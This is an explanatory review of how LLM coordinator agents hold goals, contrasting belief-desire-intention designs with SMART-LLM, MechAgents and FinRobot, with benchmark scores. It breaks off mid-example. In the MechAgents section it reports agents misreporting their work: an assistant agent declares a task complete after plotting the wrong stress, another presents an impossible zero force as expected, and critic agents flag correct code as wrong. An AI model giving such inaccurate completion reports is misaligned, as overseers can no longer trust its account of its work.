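# Goals held implicitly in LLM coordinator agents without memory

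## Coordinator agents, and where their goals can be held

A coordinator agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to split a task into parts, assign the parts to other agents, and combine or judge the results. These other agents, called worker agents, may be further LLM calls, ordinary software or robots. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), which compares LLM agents with older agent software, calls this arrangement centralised control, as opposed to systems whose agents interact as peers.

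Suppose a parent asks a coordinator agent to arrange a birthday party for ten children on Saturday, and to remember that one of them can't eat nuts. The coordinator tells one worker agent to book a hall, another to handle the invitations, and a third to "Order a chocolate cake for ten from Hill Street Bakery". The cake order doesn't mention nuts, though the coordinator may have chosen Hill Street for its nut-free kitchen, or for its prices. On Friday the bakery cancels, and the coordinator has to choose another one. The safety of the new cake may depend on whether the nut-free requirement still exists anywhere that can affect this choice.

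*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) argues that in some coordinator agents, goals of this sort exist only as vectors inside the language model, where nobody can validate them. Agiollo and Omicini judge these agents against an older design, in which a goal is a piece of data that a person can look up.

### An agent that stores its intentions

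That design is belief-desire-intention, or BDI. It goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in the 1980s described people as planners who commit to some of their wishes and then mostly stick to them. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the idea into a formal logic, and programmers built agent languages on it. A BDI agent keeps three kinds of data. Beliefs are its records of the world, which may be wrong. Desires are states of the world it is meant to bring about. Intentions are the desires it has committed to pursue, each with a plan. An agent's desires may contradict one another, such as holding a party in the park and holding it at home, but its intentions may not.

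Agiollo and Omicini set out the cycle that such an agent runs through. When the bakery cancels on a BDI version of the party planner, the cancellation arrives as a percept, or raw input. A belief revision function compares it with the agent's existing beliefs and resolves the conflict by removing "Hill Street delivers on Saturday". An option generation function uses the revised beliefs and current intentions to produce candidates: a cake from Mill Lane Bakery, a supermarket cake, or a home-made one. A filtering function removes candidates that the agent can't achieve or that clash with its other commitments, and what remains becomes an intention. The agent then selects a plan, in most BDI systems from a library that a programmer wrote in advance, and carries it out. The cycle then repeats with new input.

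The agent's belief about the Mill Lane kitchen may be false, but its memory holds an entry such as *intend(cake, nut-free, Saturday)*, which persists from one cycle to the next. A person can read this entry, and a program can check the chosen plan against it and reject an order from a kitchen that handles nuts. This check gives information about the agent's behaviour because the agent's own software uses the same entry, and if the entry is deleted, the agent stops pursuing the cake.

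How long the entry lasts also matters. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews which older agent mechanisms have counterparts in LLM systems. It describes BDI intentions as persisting until some condition for reconsidering them is met, which prevents the agent from drifting away from its goal or replanning endlessly during a long task. One gap that Fan and Lan still found in mid-2026 was the lack of a system that combines persistent intentions and rules for reconsidering them with live control over the agent's method. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) uses the same cycle to show where to put safeguards. A filter can hold back a candidate goal until it passes a feasibility check or a person approves it, and a monitor can watch whether circumstances still support an intention the agent has already adopted.

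BDI nonetheless lost ground. An's *From Symbols to Synapses* recounts that formal rules covering the variety of real situations proved prohibitively difficult to write, so researchers moved towards statistical learning from the late 1990s. In practice, many BDI implementations also don't represent goals explicitly, only the plans under way and the events that triggered them. Contrasting a transparent BDI agent with an opaque LLM agent therefore somewhat overstates BDI's transparency.

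### Four places for a goal

An LLM agent has no table of intentions unless somebody builds one for it. That leaves four places where its goal can be.

The weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model turns input into output. They can hold general tendencies, such as taking allergies seriously, but nothing about this particular party. Bădică and colleagues contrast LLMs with the expert systems of the 1980s, which had a "Tell" operation that stored facts users stated. LLMs have no equivalent. If a user types that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the fact for the rest of the session, but its weights don't change and the next user gets no benefit. To change the weights, developers have to train the model further, which is slow and expensive.

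The context is all the text the model receives in one call, including instructions, examples and earlier messages. If it includes the parent's request, it also contains the goal in plain words. Such a goal is explicit, meaning that it is text, code or logic that a person or program can read and compare with a plan.

Activations are the vectors that the model computes inside its layers while it processes a context. If the model works out that the cake order has to do with an allergy and never writes this down, the activations hold that information until the call ends. A goal that shapes the output but appears nowhere in readable form is an implicit goal. (Agiollo and Omicini evidently use "embedding space" to mean the model's internal representations in general, though strictly, embeddings are only the vectors that go into the first layer.) An implicit goal may still be readable, since researchers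 can train probes, which are small classifiers that read a given piece of information from activations.

An external store is a file, database or list outside the model. A memory module is a store that keeps information between calls and feeds it back into the context. Bădică and colleagues give libraries of learned skills and records of past attempts as examples, and count the context itself as the agent's short-term memory.

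A goal is usually in several of these places at once. While the model processes the parent's message, the nut-free requirement is in the context and, in some form, in the activations, which also draw on whatever the weights encode about allergies. It is therefore unsurprising to find an LLM agent's goal in its activations. Anyone who wants to check the agent needs to know whether the goal is also held somewhere else.

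### What passes from one call to the next

A call to a language model samples an output y from a probability distribution p(y | x; θ), where x is the context and θ is the weights. Tracing two consecutive calls shows what can carry over from the first to the second.

1. The program sends a context x₁. The model breaks it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding for each one in a table that belongs to θ.
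2. Each layer computes new vectors from the vectors of the layer before, using its own share of θ. Every activation is therefore a function of the text and the weights: a₁ = f(x₁; θ).
3. From the final vectors the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software draws one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the terms p(yₜ | x₁, y₁…yₜ₋₁; θ), one for each token yₜ. As the reply grows, the model computes activations for the new tokens too, again from text and weights.
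4. The call ends. The program keeps the reply, call it r₁, and the activations are gone.
5. For the next call the program puts together a new context x₂ from whatever it has kept: the instructions, perhaps the parent's request, perhaps r₁, the reports from worker agents. The model computes a₂ = f(x₂; θ) and samples a second reply, r₂.

The old activations a₁ appear nowhere in step 5. In symbols, p(r₂ | x₂, a₁; θ) = p(r₂ | x₂; θ): once the second context is fixed, knowing the first call's activations would not improve a prediction of the second reply. The weights are the same in both calls, so they have picked up nothing about the party in the meantime. Without a store, then, only text carries new information from one call to the next. (A memory module adds somewhere to keep the text, but the text still has to go into x₂ to have any effect. The exceptions are systems that engineers have deliberately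 built to pass activations along.)

A coordinator agent without a memory module does not necessarily lose its goal after every call. All the activations of the first call depend on x₁, r₁ and θ, so if the program sends back x₁ and r₁ in full at the start of the new context, the model recomputes the same activations for that text, including any goal they contained. (Whether they contained a definite goal is an empirical question.) The goal can be lost when the program leaves out some of the text. The model can work out again that nuts matter if the second call includes the parent's request. But if the call includes only "Order a chocolate cake for ten from Hill Street Bakery" and "Hill Street has cancelled", nothing in the context mentions the nut requirement, though the model might still choose a nut-free bakery by luck or out of general caution about children's parties.

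Commercial systems work this way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who call the AI company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation history with each request. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic store the conversation in place of the developer, so that later requests contain only the new messages. The stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request.

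"Text" here includes content that the developer may be unable to read. According to the same guide, a model's reply can include thinking blocks, which hold its reasoning before the answer. When the model is using tools, the developer must send these blocks back unchanged, but their readable field is empty unless the developer has asked for a summary. A full transcript therefore helps with continuity but is not always a full account of the agent's reasons.

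Prompt caching lets some activations outlive the call, but it can't preserve a goal that the model would not have produced again from the matching text and the weights. OpenAI's developer documentation explains that a model processing a prompt calculates key-value states, which are intermediate vectors that let it refer back to earlier tokens. A prompt cache saves these vectors, not the tokens themselves, so that a later request can skip the calculation for a beginning that matches exactly. If the two contexts share an opening passage c, the cache supplies f(c; θ), which the model would have computed anyway by reading c. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* states that caching affects only delay and cost, not the content of the output. The saved vectors are also temporary. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds them in memory for five minutes or an hour and then deletes them.

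### The claim, and how Agiollo and Omicini reached it

The claim concerns three systems: SMART-LLM, which plans for household robots; MechAgents, which solves engineering problems; and FinRobot, which does financial analysis. Agiollo and Omicini write that in each system an LLM-based coordinator encodes desires and intentions to optimise plans. Because the agents have no memory modules, Agiollo and Omicini conclude that "desires and intentions are represented vectorially in the LLM embedding space".

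They ran a set of queries through five bibliographic search engines and looked at the first five pages of results for each. They screened the results by title and abstract, and by introduction where those left doubt, then followed up the references in other surveys. This gave them 98 papers that combine machine learning with BDI or something like it, including systems whose designers never mention BDI but whose parts could be matched to parts of the BDI cycle. For each system, they recorded which parts of the cycle it covers and in what form it represents beliefs, desires, intentions and plans, for example as language or as vectors. They classified the systems by their published designs and did not measure activations, so "vectorial" here means that they saw nowhere else in the published description where the goal could be held.

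Of the survey's 98 papers, 81 deal with belief representation, planning, or both. Only six works on desires appear in the text, but the accompanying table lists fifteen, nine of them marked as vectorial; Agiollo and Omicini don't explain the difference. They found no paper that uses machine learning for option generation and three that use it for filtering intentions, all implicitly, inside neural networks. A BDI agent decides what to commit to in these two steps, so an inspector would most want to examine them, but the literature covers them least. Agiollo and Omicini attribute this to the difficulty of getting reliable, checkable behaviour from probabilistic models.

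In discussing intentions, they write that implicit modelling may be efficient but "prevents validation of the agent's intentions". They would like future systems to represent intentions explicitly, perhaps by having a generative model write them out in a symbolic form that other software can verify.

This argument about the three coordinators is flawed because it leaves out the context. A coordinator without a memory module doesn't keep its goal in an external store, but the goal could still be in the context rather than only in the activations. If the coordinator's prompt contains the user's instruction, it has an explicit goal at every call. To find out whether this is true of SMART-LLM or FinRobot, one would have to read its prompts and code.

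The survey's own entries also support this. Its tables label the desires and intentions of MetaGPT, a framework in which LLM agents take on the roles of a software company, as vectorial. Yet in the text, Agiollo and Omicini list MetaGPT among the frameworks that use memory modules to store knowledge and experience. CoELA and MetaAgents, also in that group, are labelled "language". Either the MetaGPT entry is a mistake, or the label depends on something besides memory that Agiollo and Omicini don't specify. They acknowledge that most of the papers in that group hardly discuss how their agents represent desires, so any label is partly a guess.

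A narrower version of the claim still holds. The survey's table of planning systems classifies the plans of SMART-LLM, MechAgents and FinRobot as language, so anyone can read them. But a statement of what the plan is for, which a reader would need to compare it against, may be missing. "Order a cake from Mill Lane" is a clear instruction, but without the nut-free requirement nobody can tell whether it is the right one. The user's request may supply that statement, but a coordinator also sets subgoals and makes trade-offs that no user asked for, and those are the most likely to go unrecorded.

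### Whether BDI terms fit LLM agents

All of this assumes that it makes sense to look for desires and intentions in an LLM agent. Agiollo and Omicini deliberately adopt BDI as their standard to counter a trend that Ricci, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Hourglass*, call "eliminativism", the attitude that higher-level concepts become unnecessary once people understand the lower-level machinery. They point out that chemists accept that the laws of bonding rest on physics, but don't discard those laws and think only in terms of physics. They think builders of LLM agents are doing something close to that with goals, beliefs and plans.

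People who design and use agents think in terms of goals and consequences, but they have to direct the systems through prompts, examples and turns of phrase. Ricci and colleagues argue that this gap makes it hard to assemble large systems methodically from simpler parts. They want a thin common layer of concepts, such as wishes, plans, constraints and explanations, through which people could direct any agent, whatever its underlying technology. One of the designs they suggest is a BDI agent that uses generative models at key steps of its cycle. They leave open exactly what the layer should contain.

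La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint in their position paper *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*. They object to LLM researchers who borrow terms from research on multi-agent systems without its theory. They note that most LLMs learn to answer users and get no training in dealing with other agents, and that a central LLM directing the rest may lose track of who did what, or of what an agent is trying to achieve. They particularly criticise the use of free text for coordination. "A car is coming", for example, can be information, a warning or an order, and older agent languages such as KQML make the sender mark which. In Camel, a system in which two LLMs prompt each other through a task, the models sometimes swapped roles or got stuck in endless exchanges. La Malfa and colleagues blame the reliance on natural language, but this is an argument rather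 than an experimental finding, and confusion over roles could have other causes.

The opposing view is that ordinary text is enough. La Malfa and colleagues themselves report that the agent frameworks of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI rely on simple orchestrators and fixed workflows, and that the developers see no need for special training in social behaviour. Some critics go further and question the vocabulary of agency altogether. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) argues that "agentic" language is useful as a rule of thumb but can obscure how LLMs compute.

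Defenders of ordinary text have a good case that it makes goals easy to inspect. "The cake must not contain nuts" is as easy to read in a prompt as in a table of intentions, and easier for the parent. However, a BDI agent's software looks up the entry and acts on it, while a sentence in a prompt only changes the probabilities in p(y | x; θ), so the model may still order the wrong cake.

BDI and plain language can also be combined. Bădică and colleagues see BDI concepts as being carried over into natural language, and they treat whether an LLM can really believe or want anything as secondary to the engineering. Their main example is NatBDI, an agent whose beliefs are ordinary sentences and whose plans a developer writes in a restricted form of English. A language model checks whether the conditions for a plan follow from the current beliefs, and a policy learned by trial and error takes over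 when no plan fits. Anyone can read the plans, and the BDI cycle still determines when the agent uses them.

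## SMART-LLM: a coordinator for household robots

*SMART-LLM* (Kannan, Venkatesh and Min, 2023) describes a system that turns an English instruction into a Python program for a team of household robots. It is one of the three coordinators whose goals, according to Agiollo and Omicini, exist only as vectors inside the model. But everything that passes between its stages is text, so a reader can follow a goal through the system and see where it stops being readable.

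Kannan and colleagues introduce the system with the instruction "Closing the laptop and watching TV in a dimly lit room". They point out that it doesn't mention switching off the lights. The model has to infer that a robot should do this before the TV goes on.

### From instruction to program

Kannan and colleagues print their prompts for a similar instruction, "turn off the desk and floor light and watch TV". The same four stages would handle the dimly lit room roughly as follows. Suppose a floor lamp is on and there are two robots that can move around. Robot 1 can also close things, and Robot 2 can also work switches.

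In task decomposition, the model receives a list of the skills that robots may have, the objects in the room, five worked examples in Python, and the instruction. It returns subtasks, each with a sequence of actions, as commented Python code. Here there should be three subtasks: close the laptop, switch off the floor lamp, and switch on the TV. If the model infers that the lamp has to go off, "switch off the floor lamp" appears in its output. If it doesn't, the output contains only the other two subtasks, with no sign that one is missing.

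In coalition formation, the model works out which robots could do each subtask. Its context now contains the subtasks from the previous call, the robots and their skills, details of the room, and three examples of tasks already matched with robots. It outputs a policy in words, for example that Robot 1 can close the laptop but can't work switches, so Robot 2 should take the lamp and the TV.

Kannan and colleagues give a formal condition for a correct match. Let T be the set of skills that a subtask needs, and Sₙ the set of skills that robot n has. Robot n can take the subtask if

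T ⊆ Sₙ

The lamp needs {go to object, switch off}. Robot 2 has both skills and Robot 1 has only one of them. If no single robot qualifies, a team of Q robots can take the subtask as long as their combined skills cover it:

T ⊆ S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_Q

A robot that can carry keys and a robot that can open drawers could together put the keys in a closed drawer. The condition doesn't cover a robot that has the right skill but is too weak to lift the object, so the prompt includes examples of adding a helper in that case.

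The model reads the lists and writes a policy that ought to satisfy this condition, but no program checks whether it does. Even a perfect check would not catch a missing lamp, because the condition applies to each subtask separately. If the plan leaves out the lamp, Robot 1 still qualifies for the laptop and Robot 2 for the TV.

Task allocation turns the policy into a program. The model gets the list of robots, the subtasks, the policy and four examples that include finished plans, and it returns code that assigns each action to a robot. A good program would have Robot 1 close the laptop while Robot 2 switches off the lamp, and then have Robot 2 turn on the TV.

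In the final stage, execution, an interpreter runs the program by calling the robots' built-in skills, without involving the language model. In the code that Kannan and colleagues published, one script generates the program and saves it in a folder, and a separate script runs it. If Robot 2 can't reach the lamp, nothing calls the model again to revise the plan.

### Scoring a plan that leaves the lamp on

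Kannan and colleagues tested SMART-LLM in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. For each test instruction, they wrote an answer key listing the states objects should end up in and the number of transitions, or times that one group of robots finishes and another takes over.

Suppose the answer key for the dimly lit room requires the laptop closed, the TV on and the lamp off, with one transition. In the plan, Robot 1 closes the laptop, then Robot 2 turns on the TV, and neither touches the lamp.

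| Metric | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Executability | Share of the plan's actions that the robots can carry out, whether or not they help | 1.00 |
| Goal condition recall | Share of the key's final conditions that hold at the end | 0.67 |
| Task completion rate | 1 if goal condition recall is 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Robot utilisation | 1 if the number of transitions matches the key, 0 if it equals the number of subtasks, in between otherwise | 1.00 |
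| Success rate | 1 if goal condition recall and robot utilisation are both 1, otherwise 0 | 0 |

The plan fails only because somebody wrote "lamp off" in the key. Without that line, it would get full marks on all five metrics. Whoever wrote the key also decided what the instruction means. Many people would describe a room with one small lamp on as dimly lit, and under a key based on that reading, a plan that switched the lamp off would lose marks.

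Kannan and colleagues keep the correct final states in test data files, which the coordinator never sees, and use them after the robots have finished. SMART-LLM's plans can therefore be validated against an explicit goal, but that goal is part of the benchmark. A household using the system would have no such file, so its members would have to judge the plan against their own idea of a dimly lit room.

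### Results with the models of 2023 and 2024

The benchmark has 36 instructions for teams of one to four robots. None of these instructions appear among the examples in the prompts. Kaitha and Yu later repeated the experiment, and their paper, *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025), gives a sample from each of the four categories. Elemental tasks need one robot ("Make the kitchen dark"). Simple tasks involve several objects, and every robot has all the skills ("Put apple in fridge and switch off the light"). In compound tasks the robots have different skills, but each can do its own part alone ("Cook the potato and put it in the Fridge"). Complex tasks include parts that no robot can do by itself ("Toast a slice of the breadloaf").

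These are the success rates that Kannan and colleagues report, with the number of tasks in brackets:

| System | Elemental (6) | Simple (8) | Compound (14) | Complex (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-LLM with GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SMART-LLM with Claude 3 Opus | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SMART-LLM with Llama 2 70B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SMART-LLM with GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
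| GPT-4 decomposition, rule-based assignment | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 decomposition, random assignment | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 met every goal condition on all eight simple tasks, but its success rate there was only 0.62, or five tasks out of eight. Success also requires a robot utilisation of 1, and in the other three tasks two robots worked one after the other when they could have worked at the same time. The objects still ended up as the key required, so 0.62 is not the share of instructions that GPT-4 interpreted correctly. GPT-4 completed only 0.76 of the compound tasks, so some of its failures there were failures to meet the goal conditions.

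The scores for complex tasks don't quite fit the number of tasks or the metric definitions. Each task's success is scored 0 or 1, so a single run over eight tasks can't average 0.71, though five successes out of seven would round to 0.71. By the definitions, GPT-4's completion rate of 0.85 and robot utilisation of 1.00 in this category should give it a success rate of 0.85 too. Kannan and colleagues explain neither discrepancy.

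Both baselines start from GPT-4's subtasks and change only how they are assigned to robots. The language model did better than fixed rules when robots had to form teams, where the rules fell to 0.14, but the rules did just as well on simple tasks. The comparison doesn't measure how well the model infers unstated subgoals, because that happens during decomposition, which all three GPT-4 versions share.

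Kannan and colleagues also tested tasks for which no robot had the necessary skills. GPT-4 and Claude 3 detected this and produced no plan, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 assigned the work to unsuitable robots anyway. The paper gives no counts for these trials because its metrics require a feasible plan.

SMART-LLM tested how much results vary by running one randomly chosen task from each category five times with GPT-4. The elemental, simple and compound tasks succeeded every time. The complex task averaged 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.40, because the model sometimes assigned the wrong robots. One task per category is too few to show how stable the system is in general, but the same instruction and prompts did not always produce the same plan.

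The prompts contain comments on individual lines of the example code and short summaries of what each example task is for. When Kannan and colleagues removed only the comments, GPT-4's average success rate fell from 0.75 to 0.48. It fell to 0.61 when they removed only the summaries, and to 0.41 when they removed both. Removing both also lowered the share of goal conditions met from 0.94 to 0.66, so the lower success rate was not just a result of slower plans. Plain-language explanations of purpose had a large effect on what the robots did, although the experiment changed only the examples and not the user's instruction.

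Skipping coalition formation lowered success to 0.60, with the largest drop on elemental tasks. All the allocation examples involved teams, and without the coalition step the model assigned several robots to jobs that needed one. The examples had in effect taught it to prefer teams, a preference nobody had stated or wanted.

### How much of the goal is unwritten

Most of SMART-LLM's goal is written down as text, not held "only in the embedding space". The instruction is in the context of the first call, and the subtasks, the policy and the program are text. The lamp subtask can reach the robots only if the model has written it down. The program directs the robots during execution, and it resembles an intention in a BDI agent in one respect, in that the robots will leave the lamp on if someone deletes the line that switches it off.

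However, like the cake order, the program records actions but not the state they are meant to achieve. Even someone who has the original instruction must decide what "dimly lit" requires, such as whether a second lamp behind the sofa should also go off, and SMART-LLM never asks the model to write that decision down as a condition. Agiollo and Omicini's concern applies to how the model interpreted the instruction when it chose these subtasks. That interpretation is a far smaller part of the system than their wording suggests, and developers could expose much of it by having the model list the final conditions before it plans.

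### What later coordinators changed

The scores above come from models that have since been replaced, and other researchers have not always been able to reproduce them. Kaitha and Yu ran the same 36 tasks and got success rates of 0.56, 0.31, 0.10 and 0.18, from elemental to complex. The benchmark was partly at fault. At first, 22% of the tasks wouldn't load because their files contained syntax errors or lacked essential fields such as object states. The benchmark also marked correctly completed tasks as failures because the task files and the simulator used different names for the same objects, such as "trashcan" and "GarbageCan".

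Kaitha and Yu also noticed that GPT-4 occasionally copied from the examples in its prompt. In a plan for throwing a spatula in the trash, it used the objects from an example about putting eggs in the fridge. The correct goal was in the context in plain words, but the model pursued part of another goal that was also there.

The revised system checks the output of each stage and retries if a check fails. It also stores the original instruction, the intermediate plans and the feedback. All 36 tasks then ran, and success on complex tasks rose to 0.50. But success fell to 0.50 on elemental tasks and 0.25 on simple ones, so the checks did more to help the programs run than to help them achieve the goal.

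(*RecipeMasterLLM*, a planner built on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, has a higher published score on complex tasks than SMART-LLM with Llama 2, 0.78 against 0.63. But *RecipeMasterLLM* (2025) used 1,000 sampled tasks and validated the plans with logical queries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

*LaMMA-P* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tests unstated goals more directly. It expands the benchmark to 70 harder tasks, 20 of which have deliberately vague instructions that leave the robots to infer missing details. SMART-LLM, now with GPT-4o, succeeded on 70% of the compound tasks, 20% of the complex ones and none of the vague ones. On the vague tasks, 68% of its actions were executable, but it met only 6% of the goal conditions.

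Zhang and colleagues' system, LaMMA-P, scored 0.93, 0.77 and 0.45. The language model writes each subtask's goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems, and a conventional planner then searches for actions that reach it. For "Prepare plate with egg", the written goal is that the egg is on the plate and the robot is holding neither the egg nor the plate. The written goal for the dimly lit room would include a line for the lamp.

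Zhang and colleagues tested versions with some modules missing. The results suggest that writing more down helped with vague instructions, but that the largest gain came from the reasoning between the instruction and the goal rather than from the written goals themselves. A version without the module that writes PDDL problems solved 0.20 of the vague tasks, and adding that module lowered this to 0.15, a difference of one task. A validator raised it to 0.25. Adding a module in which the model states what must be true before each action and what the action changes raised it to 0.45.

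In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning*, Kawabe and Takano (2026) raised the scores on the same 70 tasks to 0.95, 0.84 and 0.60, still with GPT-4o. Their system divides the coordinator into layers and rewrites its prompts after failures. In one task, a robot had to put a tomato in the fridge, and the plan failed because the fridge was closed. The system added to its prompt that the fridge must be opened first, and generalised this to anything with a door. The next plan left a robot standing in the way, so the system added that the robot should move aside. As with the lamp, neither requirement had been stated at first, but both were now in the prompt for later plans to use.

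This method depends on failures that the planner can detect, such as a closed fridge stopping a robot. If the model's PDDL goal leaves out a lamp that should be turned off, the planner will find a valid plan for the wrong goal, and there will be no failure to learn from.

Interacting with its surroundings can also help a model handle ambiguous commands. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tests language models in simulated smart homes. In homes of medium complexity, the small model Qwen3.5-4B handled 33% of ambiguous commands when it reasoned directly and 64% when it could interact with the home.

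Other systems include DART-LLM, which specifies how subtasks depend on each other, and COHERENT, which adjusts its plan to feedback from the robots (*Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems*, 2025). But on the 50 industrial tasks in *IMR-LLM* (2026), dependency graphs written by a language model worked well for simple jobs and were often incomplete for complex ones. In *Verification-Gated Agentic Mission-State Governance for Intelligent Industrial Multi-Robot Systems*, Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026) store the task hierarchy and the robots' commitments outside the language model. The model can propose a change, but it takes effect only if fixed code finds it consistent with the stored record.

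*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent rerun of SMART-LLM, with 20 runs in each of two household scenes. SMART-LLM's programs executed successfully 80% of the time with GPT-5, 10% in one scene and 5% in the other with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and never with Qwen3.7-Plus. The newer models often wrapped their code in explanations or formatting that the old pipeline couldn't run, and most of the Qwen runs exceeded a ten-minute limit, so the low figures mostly don't reflect failures to understand the task.

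Dai and colleagues' own system succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs in these scenes, depending on the model. The model writes a plan and a separate set of constraints in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the arm starts only after the truck has arrived". Software then checks for contradictions between the plan and the constraints and tries to compute the movements. If it finds a contradiction or can't compute the movements, the model receives a specific description of the problem and revises the plan.

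Across seven varied scenes with GPT-5, the software found workable movements in 91.4% of runs, but only 87.9% fulfilled the original instruction. Dai and colleagues describe one way a workable plan can fail to follow the instruction. In their example, two trucks were supposed to drive to their destinations in parallel, but the model's first plan had them colliding. After feedback about the collision, the model sometimes had them drive one after the other. The new plan was safe and satisfied every constraint the model had written, so the software accepted it, even though the instruction still required the trucks to drive in parallel.

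## MechAgents and FinRobot: coordinators in engineering and finance

SMART-LLM doesn't call its language model again once the robots have started. MechAgents and FinRobot, the other two coordinators that Agiollo and Omicini name, both include agents that evaluate the work after it is done. To do this, an agent needs some standard for the intended result, either from something written down or from the model itself.

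### How MechAgents divides up an engineering problem

*MechAgents* (Ni and Buehler, 2023) uses teams of GPT-4 agents to calculate how solid objects deform. The agents write programs that use the finite element method, which divides an object into many small pieces and approximately solves the equations of mechanics across them. The agents all use the same model and differ mainly in the role descriptions in their prompts.

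In the smaller of the two MechAgents teams, an assistant agent plans, writes the code and decides when the task is finished, while a second agent runs the code and returns the output. The larger team has a planner, which proposes steps and names the agent for each; a scientist, which works out the geometry, the forces and the material's properties; an engineer, which writes the code; an executor, which runs it; and a critic, which checks the plan, the code and the results. An admin agent stands in for the human user. It sets the task and, according to its role description, must approve the plan.

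A group chat manager runs the conversation by repeating three steps. It picks the next speaker based on the chat so far and the role descriptions, collects that agent's message, and broadcasts it to everyone. The coordinator's work is therefore spread over several agents. The planner splits the task, the manager decides who acts next, and the critic judges the result. Typically the planner speaks first, the engineer and executor then alternate until the code runs without errors, and the scientist and critic comment at the end. But the manager can bring in the critic earlier, for example to comment on the plan.

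Ni and Buehler wanted to see what the team could do alone, so they skipped the admin's turn whenever the chat prompted for human input. As a result, no human approved the plans. No role description in the larger team makes an agent responsible for declaring the task done. In the example below, the critic gave the final verdict, and Ni and Buehler inspected the results afterwards.

### A copper plate with a hole

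The task was to stretch a square copper plate, one metre on each side, with a circular hole of radius 0.2 metres in the middle. The left edge stays fixed and the right edge moves 0.02 metres to the right. The agents had to calculate how the plate deforms, save a picture, and find the total force on the right edge. If the plate is elastic, meaning that it would spring back when released, the equations are

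div σ = 0, with σ = λ(div u)I + 2με(u)

Here u is the displacement of each point, ε(u) is the strain, or local stretching, and σ is the stress, or internal force per unit area. I is the identity matrix, and λ and μ describe the material's stiffness. The first equation means that the forces on every small piece balance.

The smaller team wrote a program that ran without errors and reported a force of zero. The program left out the hole and the stiffness of copper, and it used the wrong equations. The force can't be zero, because a stretched plate pulls back. But the assistant explained why it had expected this result and offered to end the task.

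The larger team started with some of the same mistakes and corrected them in stages:

1. The critic commented on the plan, and the planner revised it to include the equation div σ = 0. The engineer's first program then set up the equation correctly.
2. The executor ran the program, which stopped because λ and μ had no values. The engineer added the values for copper, 76.9 and 48.3 gigapascals.
3. The critic read the code and pointed out that the hole was missing. The engineer added it.
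4. The program ran but again reported a force of zero. The critic called this incorrect and suggested several causes, one of which was that the edge labelled "2" might not be the right edge. The engineer found that the program summed the force along edge 2 without having labelled the right edge as 2. After the correction, the force was about 2.05 billion newtons.

Running the code revealed only the missing stiffness values, because the program needed them for its calculation but could still compute how a plate without a hole stretches. To notice the missing hole, the critic had to compare the code with the task, which it could do because the task was stated plainly in the chat. The zero force was harder to notice because the user hadn't said what force to expect, so the critic relied on knowledge of physics from GPT-4's training.

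In another task, Ni and Buehler asked the smaller team for the shear stress σ_xy, which measures how strongly neighbouring parts of the plate are pushed to slide past each other. The assistant's program ran smoothly but plotted von Mises stress, which combines all the stress components into one number, and the assistant declared the task complete. It corrected the plot only after a human pointed out the mistake. The larger team plotted the right quantity on its first attempt, so this task didn't show whether its critic would have caught the error.

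Even the successful copper calculation suits only a user who wanted a textbook exercise in elasticity. Ni and Buehler had that in mind, though they deliberately left the word out of the task. Someone with an actual copper plate would need a different calculation, because real copper deforms permanently long before it has stretched by 2%, and a force of 2.05 billion newtons per metre of thickness is several times what it can bear. The planner had written the elasticity equation into the plan, so the assumption was visible, but the critic still called the final force reasonable.

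Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Collaboration Dynamics and Reliability Challenges of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how often code runs but solves the wrong problem. They adapted four MechAgents tasks and tested seven teams on each, with 40 runs per team and task. On a plate-shearing task, a team made up of a coder and an executor produced code that ran in all 40 attempts but never gave the right solution. The best team on this task also had a critic and a "rebuttal" agent to challenge the critic, and it succeeded in 25% of runs.

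Critics could also do harm by reporting errors in correct code. In the failed runs of the simplest task, 16 of their 52 comments did this, and the rebuttal agents agreed with 14 of those 16. Tian and Zhang used GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, and a random speaking order instead of a chat manager, so these rates don't apply directly to MechAgents. But they suggest that one well-documented success is weak evidence that a critic is reliable.

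### How FinRobot chooses an agent

*FinRobot* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source platform whose agents forecast share prices, analyse company documents and write research reports. A Director agent assigns the tasks. It is part of the Smart Scheduler, which also tracks the available agents and adapts them to particular tasks.

During set-up, the scheduler compares the agents' answers with the best known answers and stores the results in a Task Scores database. To rank the underlying models, it scales their results on each measure to between 0 and 1, multiplies them by weights based on industry standards or expert opinion, and adds them up. The score of model i is

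Sᵢ = w₁sᵢ₁ + w₂sᵢ₂ + … + wₖsᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ is its result on measure k and wₖ is the weight of that measure. When a user submits a task, the Director evaluates it, ranks the agents by performance and relevance, and sends the task to the top one.

Yang and colleagues give no example weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user asks, "Should I be worried about my Nvidia shares?" The Director might take this as a question about next week's share price or about the company's debts. Two agents are available, and each has different scores for these two tasks.

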